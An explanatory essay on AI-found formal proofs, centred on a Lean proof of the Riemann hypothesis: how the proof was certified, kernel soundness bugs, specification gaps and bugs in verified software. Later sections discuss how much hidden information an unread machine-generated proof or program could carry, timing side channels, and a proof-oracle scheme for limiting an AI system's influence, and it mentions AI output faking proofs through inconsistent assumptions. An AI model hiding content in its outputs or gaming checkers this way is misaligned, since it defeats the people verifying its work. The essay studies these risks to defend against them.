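A good explanation leaves out what its readers already know and dwells on what will surprise them. The writer must know both the audience and the surrounding mathematics, so Farmer expects autoexplanation to be much harder than autoformalization. Farmer made this forecast in July 2026, and AI systems have since written hundreds of mathematics papers in ordinary prose. In most of them, though, the system was presenting an argument it had found in prose. Recovering the ideas from millions of lines of Lean is a different task, and the Riemann proof is the first major test of it.

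### Three older machine proofs

People have been trying to make sense of machine-found proofs since the 1990s, with mixed results. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to derive all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" do not matter. The third, with + for "or" and n for "not", is

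n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

This is easy to check in ordinary logic. The first inner part means "neither x nor y" and the second means "y but not x". Together they cover every case in which x is false, and negating that gives x. It was harder to show that everything else follows. Alfred Tarski and others tried and failed. In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, succeeded after searching for about eight days.

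The proof was short enough to print, but its equations had so many layers of brackets that people could barely read them. Within a few years, Bernd Dahn had reorganized it and Louis Kauffman had redrawn it with nested boxes in place of the brackets. People can now follow the argument. It helped that the proof was short and that Dahn and Kauffman already knew its goal, because Steven Winker had shown that finding elements with one special property would be enough.

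The Erdős discrepancy problem concerns infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. Paul Erdős conjectured that for any such sequence and any limit, there is a whole number d for which the running total of the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on eventually gets further from zero than that limit, either above or below.

If the limit is 1, a person can show that any sequence exceeds it by the twelfth term. After an even number of terms the sum is even, so to stay within the limit it must be 0. The selected terms must therefore cancel in pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. If the sequence starts with +1, the remaining values follow one by one.

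| Term | Cancels with | Using d = | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1st | 1 | −1 |
| 4th | 2nd | 2 | +1 |
| 3rd | 4th | 1 | −1 |
| 6th | 3rd | 3 | +1 |
| 5th | 6th | 1 | −1 |
| 10th | 5th | 5 | +1 |
| 9th | 10th | 1 | −1 |
| 12th | 9th | 3 | +1 |
| 12th | 10th | 2 | −1 |

The twelfth term would have to be both +1 and −1, so no such sequence exists. Starting with −1 just reverses all the signs.

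In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a SAT solver to show that, for a limit of 2, a sequence can last for 1,160 terms but not 1,161. The solver's certificate took up 13 gigabytes, and nobody made it readable. In 2015 Terence Tao proved the whole conjecture, for every limit, with a conventional argument that built on an online collaboration called Polymath and on new work in number theory by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. Tao's proof did not use the certificate. It explains why the sums must keep growing, but it does not produce the number 1,161, which still depends on the computer.

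In 2000 Stephen Wolfram found that a single short equation is enough for all of Boolean algebra. If a·b means "a and b are not both true", the equation is

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c.

Checking all eight combinations of "true" and "false" for the letters confirms that the equation holds. An automated prover needed roughly a hundred steps to show that the usual laws of logic follow from it, and most of the intermediate formulas look like nothing in a textbook. The proof is tiny by the standards of 2026, and anyone can check each step by hand. Yet in his January 2025 essay *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Wolfram still regarded it as essentially incomprehensible and considered whether some proofs have no version that makes sense to people. The failure to find an explanation in 25 years shows that a short proof can stay obscure, but not that no explanation exists, especially as few people have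 looked for one.

### Maps of the Riemann proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the Riemann proof within a day because dozens of people compiled the code and compared the results. The work of explaining the proof is harder to divide, and most attempts so far have produced only maps of the proof.

*The Lean Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) maps the proof's 175,187 files as clickable rectangles. Two files contain the whole claim, one stating it and the other proving it by citing theorems from the rest. The longest chain of dependencies between files has 203 links. The map also colours each file by its field of mathematics, but the classifier's labels match a language model's reading only about half the time. It locates the steps of Alpöge's timeline in the code using an outline by a GitHub user, who matched them by searching the code and reading parts of it.

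In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compared the proof with four others, including those of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and assigned each Lean file to one of them by the names it contains. The Riemann proof spans the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five proofs. Zador is not a mathematician and warns that the sorting was automatic. If the figures are roughly right, they help explain why so few people can read the proof, since hardly anyone knows that many fields well. They don't explain why the theorem is true, and Zador says that mathematicians are still working to understand it.

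*The Riemann Handbook*, a book by a GitHub user, rewrites a Lean proof of the hypothesis as ordinary mathematical prose. Its readers don't have to learn Lean, though Farmer considers that the easy part.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* is more useful because it separates the part that people understand from the part they don't. The two parts meet at the upper limit on the weighted count of primes. One part derives the Riemann hypothesis from this limit, and two kernels have checked it on its own. The other, harder part establishes the limit. The kernels accepted it within the complete proof, but Naskręcki's project has checked only some of its steps individually.

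The upper limit is a cut in Gentzen's sense, an intermediate claim that is proved separately and then used in the rest of the proof. If the proof relied on it only once, it would take up more space than it saved by Aryal's formula. But it may be the most valuable claim in the proof for readers, because they can look for a simpler proof of the limit without changing anything after it.

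## What must people still read after a machine has checked the rest?

People could accept the Riemann hypothesis without reading 17 million lines of Lean, but they still had to read some of what the check depended on. A passing check means what people take it to mean only if the proof's *trusted base* is right. The trusted base consists of the formal statement, the definitions it relies on, the axioms, the kernel, and the software and hardware that run the kernel. The proof itself, however long, is not in the trusted base, because a mistake in it would make the check fail.

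On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. As Torres lists them, they are whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel. Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs somebody who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

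### Does the statement match?

Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem was false because ℕ, Lean's symbol for the natural numbers, includes 0, which allows a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Requiring a and b to be greater than zero fixes the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false. Suppose an author meant to write n ≥ 3 but also left in the condition n < 3 from an earlier draft. No number meets both conditions, so the statement makes no claim about any number, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Rute (2025) wrote in the Lean community's online chat that placing inconsistent assumptions before a theorem is a simple way for AI output to look like a proof when it isn't one, but that such tricks had been rare so far.

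The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis also uses ℕ, and there ℕ needs to include 0. The statement excludes every zero of the zeta function of the form −2(n + 1), and n = 0, 1, 2 gives −2, −4 and −6. It also excludes s = 1. The zeta function is infinite there, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one, and the extra condition keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

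Most of the formal statement's content is in Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`, which a reader also has to trust. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib and also proved Dirichlet's theorem that suitable sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... contain infinitely many primes. A bad definition in this area would probably have obstructed such proofs, so they are a useful test of it.

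Other statements need far more reading. Somebody has proposed a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unproved claim about shapes defined by polynomial equations, for a collection of conjectures that Google DeepMind maintains. According to Xena, that formal statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions.

The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem sorts them into infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The file that states the theorem is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. A reader needs to read only about 5,600 of those lines, which contain the definitions that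 matter. But Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition described the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real group would be missing from the theorem's list. The theorem would then be false, and no valid proof could exist. The proof is therefore good evidence that the list omits nothing, but weaker evidence that the definitions don't let too much onto it, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove. The Hodge conjecture has no proof, so its statement can't be checked this way.

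Sometimes the mismatch is obvious to anyone who looks. OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code omits the paper's main claim. OpenAI never said that the code included it. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete and included whatever it had.

### Does the code compile, and what does it prove?

When Lean compiles a project, it processes every file and checks the proofs in it. Compiling a huge project mainly requires computing power, but Buzzard first isolated Anthropic's Fermat code from the rest of his computer, because unknown code could in theory delete files. He declined to make any claim about that proof until he had seen it compile.

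Compiling is necessary but not enough. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. Authors can also declare new axioms, and nothing stops them from declaring the theorem itself as one. Most Lean proofs use only three axioms:

| Axiom | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
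| `Quot.sound` | Treating equivalent things as equal, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 |
| `Classical.choice` | Picking a member of any collection that is not empty |

A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and an unfinished proof appears in the list as an extra axiom. Rute would not rule out adding an axiom for an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thinks each added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

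The definitions in a file can also change what its theorem means. An author could define "RiemannHypothesis" as the statement that 1 = 1, prove it in one step, and have a theorem with the right name. A reader would notice this in a short file, but hardly anyone would notice it in 175,187 files.

A tool called Comparator deals with this problem. Somebody independent of the submission writes the intended statement in a separate "challenge" file. The user also lists the permitted axioms, according to Lean's documentation for Comparator. Lean's manual explains that Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it rechecks the exported proof with Lean's kernel and compares the theorem with the one in the challenge file. A person then needs to read the challenge file and the definitions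 behind it, and can ignore the rest of the submission.

The separate export also protects against faults in the software around the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found one in September. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with the blue marks that Lean's editor displays beside a checked proof. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, so a clean compilation alone could not have settled the matter.

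### Can the kernel be wrong?

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with help from AI. Lean accepted it and it contained no `sorry`, but it was not a valid proof.

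De Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define new kinds of object in terms of themselves. A tree, for example, can be a point with a list of smaller trees attached. The kernel rewrites such a definition in a simpler form and checks that instead. But if the definition included an unused parameter, the parameter disappeared in the rewriting and the kernel never checked it. The disproof put an invalid expression there and used it to derive a contradiction. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" that the Collatz conjecture is true, or that 1 = 2.

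Lean's normal interface would have rejected the invalid expression, but the disproof used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested banning such programs. De Moura replied that this would not help because an attacker could write the compiled files directly. He said the kernel has to reject bad input by itself. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later.

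Comparator alone would not have caught the bug, as Lean's release note (2026) acknowledges, because it passes the exported proof to the same kernel. Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, should have caught it. It examined the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar used a version that was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug that let the expression through. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as Lean's kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

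In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Paulson, who helped develop the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has complicated rules for definitions built in, whereas Isabelle and HOL Light derive the same facilities outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson admitted that this is laborious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

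His point about the kernel's size is strong, but the record of independent checkers soon looked better. Two days after his post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a false proof that somebody had relied on. But nanoda shared a later kernel bug described in Lean's release notes, though the developers believe that lean4lean did not. Independent checkers therefore make an unnoticed error less likely, especially if they are up to date and nobody has copied one from another, but they can't rule one out.

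A checker gives more assurance if it has a formal proof of its own correctness. The first one in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) is con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Its proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept one. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

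That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. It also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof and could in principle have a bug that let a faulty argument through. Con-leche also relies on Lean's compiler to turn its source code into a working program. To reduce the risk from a compiler bug, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. The result, con-ron, depends on a different compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same bug.

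Even a perfect kernel would not guarantee that Lean's logic is sound. Earlier work had shown that the logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible" infinite sizes exist. These sizes are so large that the standard axioms cannot prove that any exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) goes further, showing that Lean and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Logicians have studied such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction. Anyone who accepts them has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic on statements of this kind.

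### How people certified the Riemann proof

Most of this machinery was weeks or months old when Alpöge released the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities organized their certificate around Buzzard's four questions, and Sutherland published the individual results as they came in.

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The submission alters Mathlib's definitions | Compare its copy of Mathlib with the official one | All 8,322 files identical |
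| The code is broken | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| The proof assumes something unproved | List the axioms it depends on | Only the usual three |
| It proves a different statement | Compare its theorem with a separate challenge file | Two tools confirm a match |
| Its proof relies on a kernel bug | Run the exported proof through several checkers | Accepted |

The first question took almost no new work to answer, because experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof that might rely on a mistake in it. For the second, the Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. A challenge file that used only Mathlib then settled the third. All the final checks ran on the exported data, so any hostile code in the original files could not affect them.

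Lean4lean reached its default limit on the number of steps in five files, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean stopped because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof. A checker that stops in this way has neither found an error nor confirmed anything. Sutherland then used a newer con-leche, which accepted the whole proof. The next day's certificate listed both con-leche and con-ron among the programs that had checked the proof.

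AI was involved at nearly every stage. Claude found the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks. Rubinstein also used Claude Code to repeat the main checks at the University of Waterloo, starting from Alpöge's files. They relied on the output of the checkers, including nanoda, which is not Claude's work, rather than on Claude's opinion of the proof, which would have been worrying. Sutherland and Rubinstein also published their logs so that others could repeat the process.

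On 25 November, the group at Anthropic posted its much shorter version, which replaced more than 99% of the proof. Its five main theorems were identical to the original ones, so people had nothing new to read before trusting the theorem. All six of the checkers that come with Lean accepted the new proof after a five-hour run.

The six checkers may not be enough for the largest projects. De Moura mentions one Lean proof with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of using external checkers will not work at that size, and his team is working on methods that recheck only the parts that have changed.

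### When the formal proof is not the written one

Many AI results come with both a paper and a formal proof, and people may assume that checking one also checks the other. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why this is a mistake. They asked a ChatGPT model to turn a written proof into Lean. The theorem was that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorized p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor could be negative. This is wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative for the values in question. The model returned a Lean proof based on the correct factorization, and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true all along, but anyone who took the successful check as a verdict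 on the written argument would have trusted a false one.

The way such a system works makes this likely. It starts from a fixed formal statement and a written proof, drafts Lean code, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the statement, not whether it follows the written reasoning. If a written step is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

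OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof contains subtler mismatches between the paper and the Lean code. One step needs a bound on a function and its first m derivatives. The paper gets this from a bound on m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean results need m + 5, so Lean has verified a weaker claim. Both arguments split a function into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers. In the paper, a wave whose label has size r contributes at most about 1/r³. There are roughly r waves of that size, so together they contribute at most about 1/r², and adding this up over all sizes gives a finite total. The Lean version uses the extra derivative to get 1/r⁴ for each wave, which makes the sum converge even faster. The paper's stronger claim looks sound, at least at this step, although Lean hasn't checked it.

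The other mismatch concerns a limit on the effect of pressure. In the paper, the limit depends on a single measure of the fluid's local speed, while in the Lean version it also depends on how sharply the velocity changes from place to place and is proved differently. Neither limit can simply replace the other. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.

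They argue that translating the Lean proof back into English and comparing the two texts would not remove the problem, since somebody would then have to check that translation. They also prove that resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. That result concerns the worst cases and doesn't show that ordinary papers are hard to translate faithfully. A ChatGPT model found each of the Navier–Stokes mismatches in just over three minutes when asked about the relevant passage.

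This difficulty did not arise for the Riemann proof, as Torres points out, because there was no written version to compare it with. But people are now writing explanations of the proof, and the kernel's check does not cover them. Rubinstein's guide marks which of its claims come from the Lean code. A reader still has to check that the guide states those claims correctly and that the reasoning connecting them is valid.

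## What could an unread proof or program contain that its checker never looked for?

Alpöge and Claude could have written the Riemann proof in countless other ways, and Lean would have accepted any version that proved the theorem. A check tests one property of an output, such as whether a proof establishes its formal statement, and leaves everything else to the person or system that generated it. This hardly matters when people trust the generator or read its output. When they do neither, it is worth knowing how much freedom the generator had and what could result from it.

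### Counting the free choices

If N different outputs would all pass the check, the generator's freedom is log₂ N bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which output it chose. For example, if a proof has ten lemmas that don't rely on one another, they can appear in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone gives the generator about 22 bits. Separate choices multiply the number of possible outputs, so their bits add up. If each lemma could also have any of four names, that would add 2 bits per lemma, for a total of 42. If each lemma relied on the one before it, only one order would work, so the order would contribute no bits.

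If the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof contained one free yes-or-no choice in every 100 lines, those choices could carry at most 170,000 bits, enough for about seven pages of plain text. This capacity is not evidence that anybody has put anything there. Names and ordering usually reflect habit or chance.

The choices a specification leaves open can also affect a program's results. If the specification requires the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, then the only acceptable answer for 13 and 6 is 9. A weaker specification might require only a whole number between the two inputs, inclusive. That allows eight answers, from 6 to 13, so the program's choice of answer can carry 3 bits of information for this one pair of inputs. The difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted is the *specification gap*. Even the exact specification doesn't restrict how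 long the program takes, how much memory it uses or what else it does while running.

### Why the gap matters more for programs

Once people have accepted a theorem, they rely only on its statement. A later proof that cites the theorem works equally well whatever the lemmas were called. The unread text could still influence somebody who studies it, or an AI system that trains on it, but while it sits in a file it does nothing. (A misstated theorem is a real danger, but people can find it by reading the statement.)

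Anyone who runs a program gets all of its behaviour, including what the specification leaves out. Suppose a program must compare a submitted 16-byte code with a secret one and answer "yes" exactly when they match. One version compares the bytes from left to right and stops at the first difference, so it takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker who can measure the delay can work out the secret code byte by byte, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Without the delay, the attacker would have to search 256¹⁶ possibilities, a number with 39 digits. Another version always compares all 16 bytes and takes the same time whatever the code. Both versions meet the specification and could be proved to give the same answers, so cryptographers have to treat timing as a separate requirement.

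Unread proofs generally do nothing, but Lean proofs are an exception because compiling them runs code. Tactics are programs, and authors can write new ones in the same files as their theorems. A sandbox, like the one Buzzard describes on Xena, limits the damage this code can do while Lean turns the source into an export. The export contains nothing for a computer to execute, so a checker can read it without running any code from the proof. This is why the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks of the Riemann proof on an export.

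### What testers found in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with formal proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement even when some of them crash or messages go missing. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly.

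| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the program to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data |
| Specification | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that any program was correct if the prover had crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | – |

Researchers searched the verified systems for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. Users of four similar unverified systems had reported 12 in a single year. The unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the proofs do seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

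One of the specification bugs concerned repeated requests in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice. If the request is to add 1 to a counter, the server must recognize the repeat or the counter will go up by 2. IronFleet's server did recognize repeats, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification, with no warning to anyone who had assumed the proof covered repeats. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because the guarantee they had proved, as they defined it, did not include recognizing repeats. They added a comment to the code to say so.

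A bug in Verdi crashed code that had been generated from its verified part. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another tried to list all the requests the first had missed and ran out of stack memory. The function that built the list was logically correct, but nobody had proved that it would have enough stack memory to finish.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. In CompCert, which has a formal proof, they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in an early stage that the proof did not cover. One made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two other bugs came from the formal description of PowerPC processors, which left out the limit on the size of a number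 in one instruction, but the next tool in the chain rejected the faulty output. They found no bugs in CompCert's optimization stage after about six years of processor time, though every other compiler had bugs in that stage.

The most recent case involves lean-zip, the verified version of zlib that de Moura reported. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) says that Kim Morrison led the project and that Claude Code contributed about 653 accepted changes in two months. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer gave a Claude agent the code to attack, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know it was verified. The agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests, which use randomly altered input, and found no memory errors in the verified code.

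It did find two bugs elsewhere. The unverified code that opens archive files used the size stated in a file without checking it. A tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request that much memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime added 24 to n. If n was close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to a small number, and the program then wrote past the end of the reserved space. This is the same mistake as the averaging bug in binary search, but it was in code that every proof about a Lean program assumes is correct.

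Fuzzing has also exposed faults in verification tools. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes several in commercial software that chip designers use to check that a circuit matches its description in C. Manufacturers rely on the results of these tools to approve designs.

People do not always agree on where the verified part ends. In February 2026 the company Cryspen wrote that nobody had found bugs in its verified code (quoted in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, 2026, which calls the company CE Labs). *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that stopped some messages in Signal from decrypting. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant. Those four contradict Cryspen's statement only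 if "verified code" includes the specification. The distinction matters little to users, because a proof against a wrong specification cannot show that the code follows the published standard. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* does state that some of its main library is still unverified, and that users have to trust its compilers and verification framework.

### Would reading have helped?

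Fonseca and colleagues found many of their bugs by reading code and specifications, but they were specialists looking for faults. Ordinary code review, in which programmers read one another's changes before accepting them, has a weaker record. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents should take over the job, cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style, small improvements and what the code was meant to do, and seldom found deep errors in logic.

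Security flaws are easy to miss even in short, readable code. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing holidays. In one version, an employee could buy a negative number of extra days off and receive money instead of paying it. The other version had a well-known kind of database flaw, which reviewers found more easily. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code had a vulnerability and let them look again, but 60 people still did not find it.

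In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 150 participants and found that code reviewers were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability if the instructions asked them to look for security problems. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code.

Evidence from real projects is mixed. *SeRe* (2026) summarizes a study that found only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned security. Another study looked at 3,126 open-source projects and found fewer vulnerabilities in those with more thorough reviews, though teams that review thoroughly may also be more careful in other ways.

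All this research concerns code that people could follow. Reviewers would presumably do worse with CryptOpt's assembly or 17 million lines of Lean. Leaving an output unread therefore gives up a real but unreliable safeguard. Reading works best when the reader already has a particular danger in mind, and in that case it may be possible to write a specification that rules the danger out.

### Leaving the generator less freedom

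A stronger specification rules out more unwanted behaviour, and tests often show that one is needed. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applied a stricter audit to AI-written fixes for real software faults and overturned 26.8% of those that had passed every test in a standard benchmark. When AI agents wrote their own specifications first, the audit lowered their scores by 27.0 points if the specifications were in structured English, but by only 0.1 if they were formal.

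Formal specifications can be wrong too. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 verified software projects, used AI systems to try to prove that the specifications were faulty, and confirmed 38 defects by hand. In one case, no program could satisfy two of the specifications together, because one required a function to reject every character in a certain range and the other required it to accept the "=" sign, which lies in that range. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the defects and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two systems missed defects independently, the likely total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, so only a couple would remain. There could be many more if both systems tend to overlook the same defects.

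Vero's defects would make a correct program fail, so developers have a good chance of noticing them. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice, because nothing fails. Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey report on their blog, Proofs and Intuitions, that random testing revealed this weakness in 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code. Hillel Wayne argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* that AI-written specifications are typically too weak, because they state obvious properties and leave out the subtle ones that matter.

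Fonseca and colleagues suggest a practical test for missing requirements, which they call negative testing. A tool damages the program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged version still passes, the specification doesn't require the feature that broke. Their tool rediscovered IronFleet's missing requirement this way, and the average number of attempts ranged from 18 to 8,015, depending on which function it altered. Negative testing can only reveal missing requirements for features that the program already has, so it won't reveal a missing limit on running time if nobody has thought about running time.

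The other approach is to reduce the free choices directly. Tools that shorten proofs already do this safely. At one free choice per 100 lines, Anthropic's cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 would reduce the total from 170,000 bits to 760. Deleting parts of a program needs more care, because code that looks pointless may be necessary, as the copy in STOKE's multiplication routine was. Each deletion needs its own proof that the program still does the same thing.

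A standard form goes further by fixing choices that make no difference to the logic. If a tool numbers the lemmas instead of naming them and always sorts them by the same rule, the ten independent lemmas have only one possible order and the 42 bits fall to zero. Lean's export is a partial example. The identical exports of the Riemann proof show that the computers that compiled it added nothing. But a different proof of the hypothesis would have produced a different file, because a standard form can fix names and order but leaves the choice of argument to the generator.

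People could also ask a second, unrelated system to produce the proof or program again from the statement or specification alone. For a proof, they could keep the version from the source they trusted more. For a program, they could run both versions and investigate any disagreement, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. In their tests, no two unrelated compilers produced the same wrong answer. Yang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, and suggest that compilers fail differently because their internal designs differ. AI systems that learned from much the same code might write programs that fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's did. Two programs that agree on every answer could also both reveal secrets through how long they take to run.

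### Keeping only the verdict

The most drastic remedy is to throw the proof away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, considers this in an imagined conversation about a "Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle", named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem in advance and an AI system tries to prove it. The proof goes only to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not. Thermite then destroys the verifier, so people receive only a single bit, however many ways the AI could have written the proof.

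If the verifier is sound, an output of 1 means that the theorem has a proof, whatever the AI system's aims. An output of 0 means only that the verifier received no valid proof, perhaps because the system chose not to supply one. If the verdict also comes out at a fixed time, so that the delay reveals nothing, the system can influence people only by choosing whether to supply a valid proof of each theorem.

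One of Yudkowsky's speakers accepts that this might be safe but calls it useless. The speaker argues that AI safety researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, and that most of their work is thinking of theorems to prove. If the system could suggest the theorems, it would again have many ways to influence people. The objection is weaker for a famous conjecture, because mathematicians have known the statement for decades and many other results depend on the answer. The oracle is little use for software, because people who want a faster sorting routine need the routine itself, and the oracle would only tell them that one exists.

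Destroying the proof also prevents anyone from rechecking the verdict. After the kernel bug of July 2026, anyone with a Lean proof could run it again through the corrected kernel. An oracle's users would have had only the verifier's earlier output of 1, and that verifier might have had the same bug.

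## What is lost when a theorem is certain but nobody can explain it?

In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any proposition was true without giving a proof. As Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) recount in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Rav thought such an oracle would end mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Twenty years earlier, philosophers had started by worrying about whether people who cannot follow a proof know the theorem at all.

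### Tymoczko's argument that computer proofs are experiments

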